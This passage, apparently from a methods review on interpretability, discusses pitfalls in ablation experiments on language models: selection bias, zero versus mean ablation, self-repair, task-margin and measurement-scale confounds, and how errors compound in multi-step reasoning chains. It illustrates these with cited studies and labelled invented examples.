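Even a clean contrast may yield a direction that the model doesn't use. Aamir and Bin Adil scored each direction by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen reversal above a randomly chosen non-reversal, where 0.5 again means guessing. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the direction scored 0.63, better than shuffled labels, yet removing it had no detectable effect. Removing a direction that scored 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B also had no detectable effect. In Qwen2.5-7B the direction scored 0.78, and removing it cut reversals from 17.8% to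 13.0%. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but the first shows that a direction can be statistically significant even though the model doesn't use it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, reported a similar result for image classifiers, where removing units that responded selectively to one class did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

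### Choosing and testing on the same items

It is circular to try many directions, keep the one whose removal most harms performance on multi-step questions, and then report the harm on those same questions. This procedure can produce an apparent dissociation from noise alone.

Suppose a researcher tests 200 directions on 100 multi-step questions, and none of them matters. Each ablation changes nine answers by chance, and each change is as likely to turn a wrong answer right as a right one wrong. The net effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √9 = 3 points. If the results are independent, the largest drop among the 200 will typically be about 8 points. The researcher picks the direction with that drop without using the one-step questions, so its effect on them will average zero. The researcher would then report an 8-point loss confined to multi-step questions.

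Aamir and Bin Adil's search through attention heads shows how high the best score can be by chance. When they shuffled the labels in Qwen2.5-7B to remove any real signal, the best of the 784 heads still scored above 0.82 in one shuffle out of twenty. With the real labels, the best head scored 0.84, which is well above the 0.5 expected from a single head by chance but only slightly above 0.82.

Choosing the direction on one set of items and measuring the damage on another guards against searching until some direction appears to work. The layer, the number of dimensions and the strength of the intervention also need to be chosen on separate items if the experimenter chooses them by looking at the damage. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses separate sets for development, selection and testing. The effect of its chosen direction was indistinguishable from zero on the development and selection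 sets, and did not reliably exceed the effect of the control directions on the test set.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* splits its 100 items into halves, fits the direction on one half, ablates it on the other, and then swaps the halves. Ablation reduced clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9 in the first run and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the second. The two directions, each computed as a difference of means, had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions in a space this large score near 0.01. Regularised regression on the same halves separated the held-out items about as well, but its two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.29. The difference of means was therefore the more stable method at this sample size.

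The layer was chosen using probe results on all 100 items, which is a small data leak, but the choice probably mattered little because accuracy was nearly flat across the surrounding layers. A more important limit is that a high cosine shows only that the estimate is stable. If multi-step prompts are longer than one-step prompts in both halves, both will yield the same direction for length.

### Zero or the mean

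After finding a direction, the experimenter has to choose a value to replace the component along it. Morcos and colleagues compared two options in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, and found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. The units in those networks could not output less than zero, so zero was probably a common value for them.

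A direction in a language model's residual stream has no natural resting value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which ablates whole components, describes zero as "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. Other researchers substitute the value from a different prompt, or search for the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Let x be the component along the target direction. It is 18 on a one-step prompt and 22 on a multi-step prompt, so it averages 20 over a balanced set of both. On all natural text, it stays between 15 and 25. A unit in a later layer outputs 10 − x when x is below 10 and 0 otherwise.

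| | Intact | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x on the one-step prompt | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| x on the multi-step prompt | 22 | 0 | 20 |
| Output of the later unit, either prompt | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both ablations erase the difference between the prompts, but zeroing also pushes x far below its normal range and activates a unit that is inactive on all natural text. Damage caused by that unit is not evidence of what the model normally uses the direction for.

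Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a route a hidden pathway. In one case, in a small network they worked out by hand, adding the average difference between two classes changed the network's decision only by activating a unit that no natural input activates. They also prove that, for almost any shape of data, replacing one coordinate at a time will eventually produce unnatural combinations, even when each value is normal by itself. Mean ablation can also produce unnatural activations. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, setting both coordinates to their averages puts every day at the centre, where no day naturally lies. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but experimenters have to check whether it does.

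Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacement values on one scale. For a pair of contrasting prompts, let m be the midpoint of their components and Δ the partner's component minus the prompt's own. Setting the component to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the prompt unchanged, 0 removes the contrast, and −1 gives the prompt its partner's value. In the invented case, m is 20. The one-step prompt has Δ = 4, so zeroing gives it a dose of 10, which exaggerates its own signal tenfold. The multi-step prompt has Δ = −4, so it gets a dose of −10, which gives it a one-step signal exaggerated tenfold. If the model uses this direction at all, zeroing could easily harm the multi-step prompt more than the one-step prompt, and the harm would come from adding a huge false signal rather than from removing a real one.

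Mean ablation gives both prompts a dose of 0 here only because the average comes from a balanced set. An average over one-step prompts alone would set x to 18, which would leave the one-step prompt unchanged and move the multi-step prompt by 4. The experimenter's choice of average would then have created the asymmetry. Kean and Boix-Adsera avoid this by averaging over neutral text that overlaps with none of their tasks, though neutral text can also be closer to one task than to the other. The average should also come from outside the test items, as it does in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), which computes it on the items used for selection.

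### How widely to remove it

Kean and Boix-Adsera ablate at a single layer. Aamir and Bin Adil remove the component at the start, middle and end of every layer's computation, so that nothing can restore it. This is more thorough but makes the result harder to interpret, because a direction estimated at layer 40 may have another use at layer 5, and removing it everywhere disrupts both uses. If an all-layer ablation impairs the model, repeating it one layer at a time can show where the model relies on the direction, as long as later layers don't undo the change.

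Experimenters also choose how many dimensions to remove. Removing one may not be enough if the feature spans two, but each extra dimension risks removing something unrelated. Kean and Boix-Adsera needed two dimensions in Qwen3-8B and one in Gemma-4-12B at the layers they selected.

Most studies remove the same direction from every prompt, but some, such as the J-space ablation, choose vectors separately for each input. This can target a concept that changes from question to question. It can also remove more from one task's prompts than from the other's, so the experimenter should measure how much the ablation removes from each.

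### Other features along the same direction

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions only if some of their directions overlap. Ablating one direction then weakens every feature that overlaps with it. If another feature's direction has cosine c with the ablated direction, the signal that a later layer reads along the other direction falls by a fraction c². A cosine of 0.3 reduces the signal by 9%, and a cosine of 0.7 reduces it by 49%.

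Suppose the feature with an overlap of 0.7 helps the model recognise rare names, and the multi-step questions contain more rare names than the one-step questions. Ablation will then lower the multi-step score more than the one-step score, even if the target direction has no part in chaining. The experimenter can estimate directions for length, difficulty and subject matter, and remove their components from the target direction before ablating it. This corrects only for the features the experimenter measured, and it may also remove part of a real chaining signal that overlaps with them.

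### The computation and its report

A direction can help turn a finished answer into a token without helping to work out the answer. Ahmad and colleagues found a single neuron in Llama-3-8B that promotes words such as "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". When they set the neuron to the value it takes on the opposite statement, the model's margin between true and false answers fell by 53%. Disabling such a neuron might harm any task with true/false answers, however many steps the task takes.

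A difference in answer format confounds the comparison between the two tasks. If the multi-step task asks for 1 or 2 and the one-step task asks for a city, ablating a direction that carries the labels 1 and 2 will harm only the multi-step task. To distinguish damage to the computation from damage to the ability to express the answer, the experimenter gives both tasks in both answer formats.

| | If the direction carries the multi-step computation | If it carries the labels 1 and 2 |
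|---|---|---|
| Multi-step task, answers 1/2 | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| Multi-step task, answers A/B | accuracy falls | accuracy holds |
| One-step task, answers 1/2 | accuracy holds | accuracy falls |
| One-step task, answers A/B | accuracy holds | accuracy holds |

Only the first row, where the two explanations agree, comes from the original multi-step experiment. The intact model should score about equally well in both formats; otherwise, changing the labels also changes the difficulty.

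If ablation removes the computation but leaves the model able to use the labels, the model should guess and score about 50% on a balanced two-choice test. A score near zero, like the one Kean and Boix-Adsera found after ablating a late layer of Qwen3-8B, means the model almost always chooses the wrong label or writes something that isn't a label.

Using new labels for the options does not rule out a more abstract output channel, such as one for "the first option" whatever its label. To test for one, the experimenter can reverse the order of the options on half the items, or ask for answers in the model's own words. With open answers, it helps to pair questions that have the same final answer token but need different numbers of steps. "The number of legs on a spider is" takes one step, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" takes two, and the answer to both is "8". If the ablation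 only stops the model from producing "8", it should harm performance on both.

### Compensation by later layers

Later parts of a model can make up for some of what an ablation removes. This effect, called self-repair, can hide the model's dependence on the ablated direction. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 5 points in the model's internal scores on both a one-step and a multi-step question, and the ablation reduces each lead by 6 points. If later layers restore 3 points on the one-step question and none on the multi-step question, the right answer still leads by 2 points on the one-step question but trails by 1 on the multi-step question. Only the multi-step answer changes, although the model relied on the direction equally for both questions.

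It is tempting to picture the later layers noticing a gap and filling it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing of the kind needs to happen. Many components already push against the model's answer in normal operation, and they push less when the signal they oppose gets weaker. In the four language models they studied, a component's contribution to the answer followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

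where λ is the dose applied to the main truth-carrying neurons, "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on those neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. Components with a negative γ act as counterweights. One in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the answer's margin in the intact model and +3.9 once the truth signal had been pushed far enough the other way.

Of 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with a median error of about 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a switch that turns on only after damage. But the evidence comes from a single true/false task and from components chosen because their vocabulary concerned truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*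 (2026) adds some wider support by reporting that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token of ordinary text, without any ablation.

Counterweights may be only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) took Pythia-410M, a small open model, and removed ten attention heads that retrieve earlier text, one after another. Suppression of copied words faded almost to nothing, as expected under the counterweight account, but backup heads also contributed more. Once the suppression is gone, easing it can no longer offset further damage, so a model might tolerate a mild ablation but deteriorate quickly under a stronger one. Detecting this would require testing several ablation strengths rather than one.

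*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method is to remove the primary components and then look for others whose removal now does much more harm than before. In GPT-2 Small, on a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence, this method found the backup heads that earlier researchers had documented.

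The same procedure can test a one-step task that seems unaffected by removing the target direction. If removing the direction and a suspected backup together does far more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone, the one-step task probably relied on the direction too, and the damage looked selective only because the backup compensated. Researchers should measure harm by the right answer's lead over its rivals, because accuracy can stay unchanged while that lead shrinks from 5 points to 1, then collapse after another small drop.

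## Task difficulty and the scale on which damage is measured

The same internal damage can reduce accuracy more on one task than on another because tasks differ in their margins, where a question's margin is the right answer's lead over its best rival. Suppose an ablation reduces every question's margin by the same amount. The model gets a question wrong when the margin falls below zero, so a task loses accuracy only if some of its margins were smaller than the reduction.

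### Wide and narrow margins

The table gives invented margins for ten one-step and ten multi-step questions, all of which the intact model answers correctly. The ablation subtracts 3 from every margin.

| | Margins before | Margins after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step task | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step task | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | −2, −2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 60% |

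Accuracy falls by 40 points on the multi-step task and not at all on the one-step task, although the ablation damaged all twenty questions equally. A stronger ablation that subtracted 6.5 from every margin would leave accuracy at 50% on the one-step task and 10% on the multi-step task, so the one-step task would no longer look unaffected. An ablation that raised some margins and lowered others at random would still change more answers on the multi-step task, because its margins are narrower.

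Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in four untargeted ways: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random neurons and deleting random layers. Sixteen short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order regardless of the kind of damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 within a model. Each extra number in an addition problem made the task more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage they compared. None of this damage targeted reasoning, so a loss that grows with the number of operations is not by itself evidence that an ablation has hit a reasoning mechanism.

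Tasks with smaller average margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks. Intact accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of seven models. An exploratory fit suggested that fragility is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the margin. Under that rule, halving the margin quadruples fragility, so damage that leaves one task with 90% of its original score above chance would leave a task with half the margin at 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its own.

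Margins were much less informative within a task. Among facts the intact model knew, the margin on an individual fact hardly predicted whether it would survive compression (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13). This may be because real damage shrinks some margins far more than others, or because a margin measured against a few listed candidates leaves out the competing answers that matter when the model writes its own. The shared order also did not reliably hold for long written answers. In three of four models, school maths problems with written working ranked as more fragile under one pruning method than under noise.

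### Ceilings and floors

An ablation can greatly reduce a model's margin for the correct answer with little effect on accuracy when accuracy starts near 100%, and it cannot lower accuracy that is already 0%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example of each starting point. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on completing a repeated sequence of four words and 0% on adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Any ablation that lowered the copying score would therefore have appeared to leave arithmetic intact.

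Huang avoided this by measuring the log-probability the model gave to the right answer. Removing a single one of the five attention heads that mattered most to copying lowered this log-probability by an average of 0.41 nats (natural-logarithm units) on copying and about 0.27 on arithmetic. The difference of 0.14 was suggestive compared with the difference for random heads (p = 0.078), but it shrank to 0.06 in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). The damage was mostly common to both tasks, though measuring accuracy would have made it look like a clean dissociation.

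Even with a continuous score, damage to two different tasks is hard to compare. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, ablated parts of small models one at a time and compared the damage to two abilities, ranking a word above a rival and producing it. In GPT-2 the largest damage to production was more than 100 times the median. Even after standardisation, the difference between the two damages mostly reflected whichever was larger. Three such indices correlated with the total size of the lesion at between −0.88 and −0.97, so the largest lesions appeared the most selective on each index. Converting the damages to ranks removed the correlation, but a difference between ranks cannot exceed 1, and across several hundred sites chance alone produced differences as large as 0.96. Even the largest possible effect would therefore barely exceed chance.

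### Correcting for chance

Multiple-choice tasks have a higher floor than tasks with open answers, because guessing earns some marks. The usual correction gives the share of the above-chance score that survives:

(ablated accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance).

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of removing a single early-layer attention head from Llama-3.1-8B. The last column of the table applies the correction to three of the paper's benchmarks: GSM (school maths problems), MMLU (four-choice exam questions) and BoolQ (yes/no questions).

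| | Intact | Head removed | Points lost | Chance | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 78.5% | 1.2% | 77.3 | 0% | 2% |
| MMLU | 68.0% | 23.2% | 44.8 | 25% | −4% |
| BoolQ | 84.1% | 58.9% | 25.2 | 50% | 26% |

The model lost far more raw points on maths than on exam questions, but after correcting for chance, it had lost everything on both. The 26% left on BoolQ may also be too high, since a model that always gives the more common answer scores above 50% if the answers are unbalanced. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models drift towards the more common answer.

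Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of tasks by fragility, correcting for chance or comparing tasks within one answer format. In nine of them, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed. In one study, longer prompts lowered Mistral-7B's score by 34 points on maths problems and 20 on MMLU. As a share of the model's score above chance, the loss was 48% on maths and 70% on MMLU.

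The correction is unstable for tasks the intact model barely manages, because it divides by the small gap between the model's score and chance. If the intact model scores 30% on a four-choice task, where chance is 25%, a two-point change in the ablated model's score moves the corrected score by 40 percentage points. The correction also doesn't account for differences in difficulty between tasks with the same chance level. In the running example of capitals and rivers, both tasks ask for names, so chance is close to zero and the correction changes little. The ablated model still keeps 94% of its one-step score and 78% of its four-step score, so the ablation looks as selective as before.

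### Five ways to score the same result

In the hypothetical example, ablation lowered one-step accuracy from 96% to 90% and four-step accuracy from 85% to 66%. Whether this damage counts as selective depends on the scale used to measure it. Besides raw accuracy, the scale can be log-odds, defined as ln(a/(1 − a)) for an accuracy a, or the normal score, which is the value below which a fraction a of a standard normal distribution falls.

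| Measure of damage | One-step task | Four-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 6 | 19 |
| Share of intact score lost | 6% | 22% |
| Loss in normal score | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Loss in log-odds | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Factor by which errors increased | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The same four accuracies give different comparisons of the damage depending on the scale. The four-step task lost three times as many percentage points of accuracy as the one-step task, but the two losses are nearly equal in log-odds, and the one-step task had a slightly larger proportional increase in errors. A researcher could defend any of these measures.

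The margin model supports measuring damage in log-odds. Suppose the margins within a task follow a logistic distribution, which is close to a bell curve, with mean μ and spread s. The log-odds of a right answer are then μ/s. Subtracting δ from every margin reduces the log-odds to (μ − δ)/s, so tasks with the same spread lose the same amount, δ/s, however easy they were before the damage.

The two tasks' losses in percentage points will differ, because a small drop in log-odds lowers accuracy by about a(1 − a) times that drop, where a is the accuracy before the ablation. This factor is 0.038 at 96% and 0.128 at 85%, so uniform damage should lower accuracy on the four-step task by about 3.3 times as many points as on the other task. The invented ablation lowered it by 3.2 times as many. Uniform damage therefore predicts the result about as well as a reasoning mechanism does, though the agreement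 does not prove that the damage was uniform, since margins may follow some other distribution and the two tasks may have different spreads.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when an ablation harms one task more than the other. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which recall declined more in one condition than in another between 5 and 20 seconds. Whether people forgot faster in that condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a right answer. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. Forgetting was faster in that condition on two of them, equally fast in both conditions on the third, and slower on the fourth.

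Ceilings and floors are only extreme cases of this problem, which can arise wherever the curve bends. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an example from driving. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes are equal in kilometres per hour but unequal in minutes. Of the 66 significant interactions they classified from one year of a psychology journal, only four were clearly ones that no change of scale can remove.

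A monotone change of scale preserves the order of the scores but can stretch or shrink the gaps between them. A larger loss on the multi-step task remains larger under every such change in two situations. Either the one-step score does not fall at all, or the multi-step score starts at least as high as the one-step score and ends at least as low, with a real difference at one end or the other. For example, if the multi-step score falls from 90% to 66% and the one-step score falls from 85% to 80%, the multi-step fall covers the entire range of the one-step fall, so it remains larger after any rescaling. The falls in the running example, from 96% to 90% and from 85% to 66%, do not overlap, so a change of scale can make either one larger.

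Relying on a one-step score that did not fall is risky. Wagenmakers and colleagues class interactions that depend on such a score as borderline, because failing to detect a change is not evidence that none occurred. Tests with scores near the ceiling have especially little power to detect a change.

Loftus adds that knowing something about the curve can help. If accuracy flattens as it approaches 100%, then a one-step task that starts higher than a four-step task and still loses more points must have lost more underlying strength. In the usual ablation result, however, the lower-scoring task loses more points, and flattening alone can produce this pattern.

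Experiments with at least three tasks and three strengths of ablation allow another test, which can detect a real interaction even when no scores cross. The table shows Loftus's invented figures, relabeled as an ablation study.

| | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Mild ablation | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Strong ablation | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Suppose each ablation reduces the model's strength by the same amount on every task, measured on some hidden scale. Let H, M and E be the intact model's strength on the hard, medium and easy tasks, and let m and s be the amounts that the mild and strong ablations remove.

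1. The intact model does better on the medium task than the mildly ablated model does on the easy one (70% against 65%), so M > E − m.
2. The mildly ablated model does better on the hard task than the strongly ablated model does on the medium one (45% against 35%), so H − m > M − s.
3. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling M and m gives H > E − s. The intact model should therefore do better on the hard task than the strongly ablated model does on the easy one.

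It scores lower, 50% against 55%, so no hidden scale makes the damage equal. Real scores have sampling error, and *The monotonic linear model* (2024) addresses how to test statistically for removable interactions.

### When each task has its own curve

All these tests assume that the same function turns underlying strength into accuracy on every task, but two tasks can have different performance/resource curves. In the example of twenty invented questions at the start, the damage to both tasks was equal. Yet both scores began at 100% and only the multi-step score fell, so the interaction remains under any change of scale applied equally to both tasks.

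Psychologists who study schizophrenia met this problem in the 1970s. Their patients did worse than healthy people on almost every test, so the deficit was larger on whichever test better separated strong performers from weak ones, a property called discriminating power. Loren and Jean Chapman described the problem in a book and a paper in 1973. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (Chapman and Chapman, 1984), they recall that they began to suspect it when they were puzzled by contradictory findings, including some of their own. They concluded that a surprisingly large number of results were artefacts. The greatest deficits appeared on tests with the highest reliability and the widest spread of scores, which tend to consist of items of middling difficulty. In the running example, the four-step task is more sensitive because an accuracy of 85% is nearer the middle than 96%.

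Chapman and Chapman recommended matching tests on reliability and on the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of item difficulty, using data from healthy people only. The equivalent in an ablation study is to match the tasks using the intact model's results before looking at any damage.

*The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* reports such a check on a verbal and a spatial memory task. The experimenters had no double dissociation, so they had to rule out a difference in sensitivity between the tasks. They multiplied each task's variance in the calm condition by its reliability, which gave 33 for the verbal task and 49 for the spatial one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (t = 1.92, with about 2.07 needed), so the result is weak evidence that the tasks were equally sensitive.

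### Hard one-step tasks and easy chains

The most direct remedy for unequal difficulty is a set of one-step questions about facts so rare that the intact model scores no higher on them than on the chains. Wang and Bagci counted how often each capital city appears together with its country in a large collection of text. Among capitals the intact models knew, the rarer pairings failed earlier in all eight models. The capital's frequency predicted survival even with the country's frequency held constant (correlations of 0.48 to 0.70), but the country's frequency had little effect with the capital's held constant. Experimenters should therefore choose questions with obscure answers, since an obscure subject is not enough.

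Equal accuracy on rare facts and chains does not guarantee equal margins, because a model may have learned some facts firmly and others not at all. Suppose it answers 85 of 100 rare-fact questions correctly, each with a margin of 6. It also answers 85 of 100 four-step questions correctly, with margins spread evenly from 0 to 8.5. An ablation that subtracts 1.9 from every margin changes none of the correct rare-fact answers but makes 19 of the four-step answers wrong. Uniform damage has produced a large dissociation even though the tasks were matched on accuracy. Conversely, if the target direction overlaps with a feature for rare names, the ablation will also harm the rare-fact control task through that feature and hide a real effect on chaining.

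One can instead make the multi-step task easier by linking facts so familiar that the intact model does as well on the chain as on ordinary one-step questions. If an ablation breaks these chains but spares harder one-step questions, difficulty is a poor explanation for the damage. But a model is also most likely to answer the most familiar chains by direct recall, because so much text mentions their first and last items together. Swapping the intermediate concept, as in the spider and ant experiment, can show whether the model uses it. Accuracy on easy chains is also near the ceiling, so the experimenter needs to record margins as well.

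### Matching individual questions

With enough questions, an experimenter can pair one-step and multi-step questions that have the same margin in the intact model. This deals with the rare-fact example, but the selection introduces an error. Suppose multi-step margins average 3 and one-step margins average 6. Pairs matched at 4.5 will combine multi-step questions on which the model did unusually well with one-step questions on which it did unusually badly. Some of this is a chance effect of the wording, so the margins will move back towards 3 and 6 when the experimenter rephrases the questions. It is safer to match on one wording, test on another, and confirm that the margins still agree.

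Margins are comparable only if the answers have the same form. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, writing a bare answer was about 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, and writing it inside a simple template about 2.5 times as fragile. Because the margins of individual facts predicted their survival poorly, it is also worth applying weak random damage to both sets of questions to see whether they fail at the same rate. This measures fragility directly, much as the Chapmans wanted to measure discriminating power.

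*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates the effect of difficulty from that of the type of intervention, although it alters a model's written reasoning rather than its activations. On easy maths problems, altering numbers in the reasoning left the final answer unaffected 94.5% of the time. To test whether changing numbers is a weak intervention, the experimenters made the same kind of change on harder multi-step arithmetic, where it affected the answer about 60 percentage points more often. Within either task, varying the size of the numerical change made a difference of at most 4 points. The two sets of problems probably differ in more than difficulty, but anyone who tested only the easy set would have wrongly concluded that the intervention was weak.

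### A smaller model as a picture of general weakness

An intact but weaker model can show what scores to expect from general weakness, and Gurnee and colleagues use Claude Haiku 4.5 for this. If an ablated large model matches the smaller model on one-step tasks but scores much lower on multi-step tasks, its multi-step loss is larger than general weakness would predict.

Comparing a damaged large model with a small one is reliable only to the extent that the two resemble each other. If the small model never learned to chain facts well, it will be disproportionately poor at multi-step tasks, and selective damage to the large model will look ordinary. Ordinary damage will look selective if the small model's developers trained it heavily on worked problems.

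Testing several models of different sizes, or one model at several levels of general damage, gives a curve for comparison instead of the single point that one small model gives. Allen and Cocchini propose a performance/performance curve, which plots patients' scores on one task against their scores on another. If both tasks depend on one capacity, each level of that capacity determines both scores, so every point falls on the same rising curve. Researchers can check this without measuring the capacity or knowing how it relates to accuracy.

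Suppose that general damage that lowers the one-step score to 90% usually leaves the four-step score at 80%. The ablated model's 66% then lies well below the curve for general damage, and rescaling either axis cannot put it on the curve. If general damage also leaves the four-step score at 66%, the ablation has done nothing beyond what general damage would do. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends a similar comparison for its own results, because its main ablation severely damaged the model's ability to predict text. It proposes varying which parameters researchers remove while keeping the overall loss of language ability the same.

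## Number of steps and length of text

A chain of reasoning fails if any of its steps fails, so an ablation that makes every step slightly less reliable harms long chains more than short ones. This is true even if no part of the model is responsible for chaining. If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ.

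In the running example, the ablation lowered the one-step score from 96% to 90%. If every step of the four-step task is as reliable as naming a capital, the intact model should answer 0.96⁴, or 85%, of the four-step questions and the ablated model 0.90⁴, or 66%, which are the scores in the example. A loss of 6 points on each step therefore explains the entire 19-point loss on the chains without any damage to a reasoning mechanism. It also explains why the ablated model finished only about 73% of the chains for which it had the capital, since the film's director, the director's country and the river take three more retrievals, and 0.90³ is 73%.

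### Predicting the chain from its steps

To test for damage beyond errors on the individual steps, a researcher can measure the ablated model's accuracy on each step separately and multiply the results. If the multi-step score falls below this product, only the shortfall could be damage to the model's ability to chain the steps together.

Suppose an ablation also damages the links between steps, so that the model carries each intermediate result into the next step with probability q. A chain of k steps has k − 1 links, and the model completes it with probability pᵏqᵏ⁻¹. The table compares the two kinds of damage.

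| Steps | Intact model (p = 0.96) | Steps harmed (p = 0.90) | Steps and links harmed (p = 0.90, q = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 66% |
| 4 | 85% | 66% | 56% |

The two ablations have the same effect on one-step questions, but the gap between them widens with every added link. Chains of several lengths are therefore worth testing. If the links are weaker, the value of q that fits the two-step score should also predict the three-step and four-step scores.

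The researcher needs a separate score for each kind of step, because an average of the scores can give the wrong prediction. If the ablation leaves three of the four steps at 100% and cuts the other, recall of rivers, to 60%, the average is 90%, which predicts a four-step score of 66%. Multiplying the four scores predicts 60%. A researcher who used the average would find 6 unexplained points and might attribute them to chaining, even though the ablation harmed only the model's knowledge of rivers.

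Raising a score to the fourth power also magnifies its sampling error. A score of 90% on 200 one-step questions has a standard error of about 2 points, but the four-step prediction based on it has a standard error of about 6 points. If there are also 200 four-step questions, the observed score must fall about 14 points below the prediction for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With 2,000 one-step questions, a difference of about 8 points is enough.

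### Checking the parts of each question

In a stronger version of the test, the researcher asks the ablated model all the component questions of each chain and scores the chain only if the model answers every one correctly. This excludes chains that depend on facts the ablation erased.

Suppose there are 100 four-step questions, and the ablated model can answer every individual step for 66 of them. If it also answers 65 of those 66 full questions, its ability to chain steps is intact. If it answers only 40, it failed 26 questions even though it could answer each step, so missing facts are a poor explanation for those failures.

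*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) compares models using a similar measure and warns that scoring each model on its own subset of questions is misleading, so it keeps only questions whose parts all the models answer. The same precaution applies when comparing the intact and ablated versions of one model. The facts that survive an ablation are probably the ones the model knew best, and these may also be the easiest to chain. Both versions should therefore be tested on the same chains, limited to those whose parts both can answer.

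A correct answer to a component question doesn't prove that the ablation left that step unharmed. The model may still name the director with a reduced margin, but the signal may be too weak for the next step to use. If the model still answers chains with large component margins correctly after the ablation but fails on those with small margins, weakened facts are the more likely cause of the failures.

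### Knowing both facts without combining them

Intact models often fail the question-by-question test too. Most of the evidence comes from two-hop questions, which link two facts through an unstated middle item called the bridge. In "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", the bridge is John Lennon. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Ofir Press and colleagues with defining the compositionality gap, where models fail two-hop questions even though they know both facts.

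Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models correctly answered 19 or 20 of the questions for each hop alone, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions as first phrased. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge (the answer to the first hop), such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

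The gap can be much wider. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught Llama 3 8B invented facts for the first hop, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and relied on the model's existing knowledge for the second, such as who created that language. The model correctly answered more than 99% of the first-hop questions and about 65% of the second-hop questions. If the two steps succeeded independently, it would score about 64% on the two-hop questions, but it scored roughly 20% when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

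If an ablation had produced those scores, they would have looked like strong evidence of damage to a reasoning mechanism. A shortfall against the product is therefore informative only when compared with the intact model's shortfall. Here the intact model scored 31% (20/64) of the predicted value, so an ablation would have to lower that ratio to show damage to chaining.

Balesni and co-authors trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the single facts and could combine them in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to name the city directly. Llama 3 8B did better when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure on questions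 such as the birthday of someone's friend. Models that identified the friend and knew the friend's birthday still could not combine the two for a held-out group of people.

The kind of bridge also matters. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* found that the best models' success rate at combining facts they knew was more than 80% when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Chains through years would therefore leave almost no correct answers for an ablation to disrupt.

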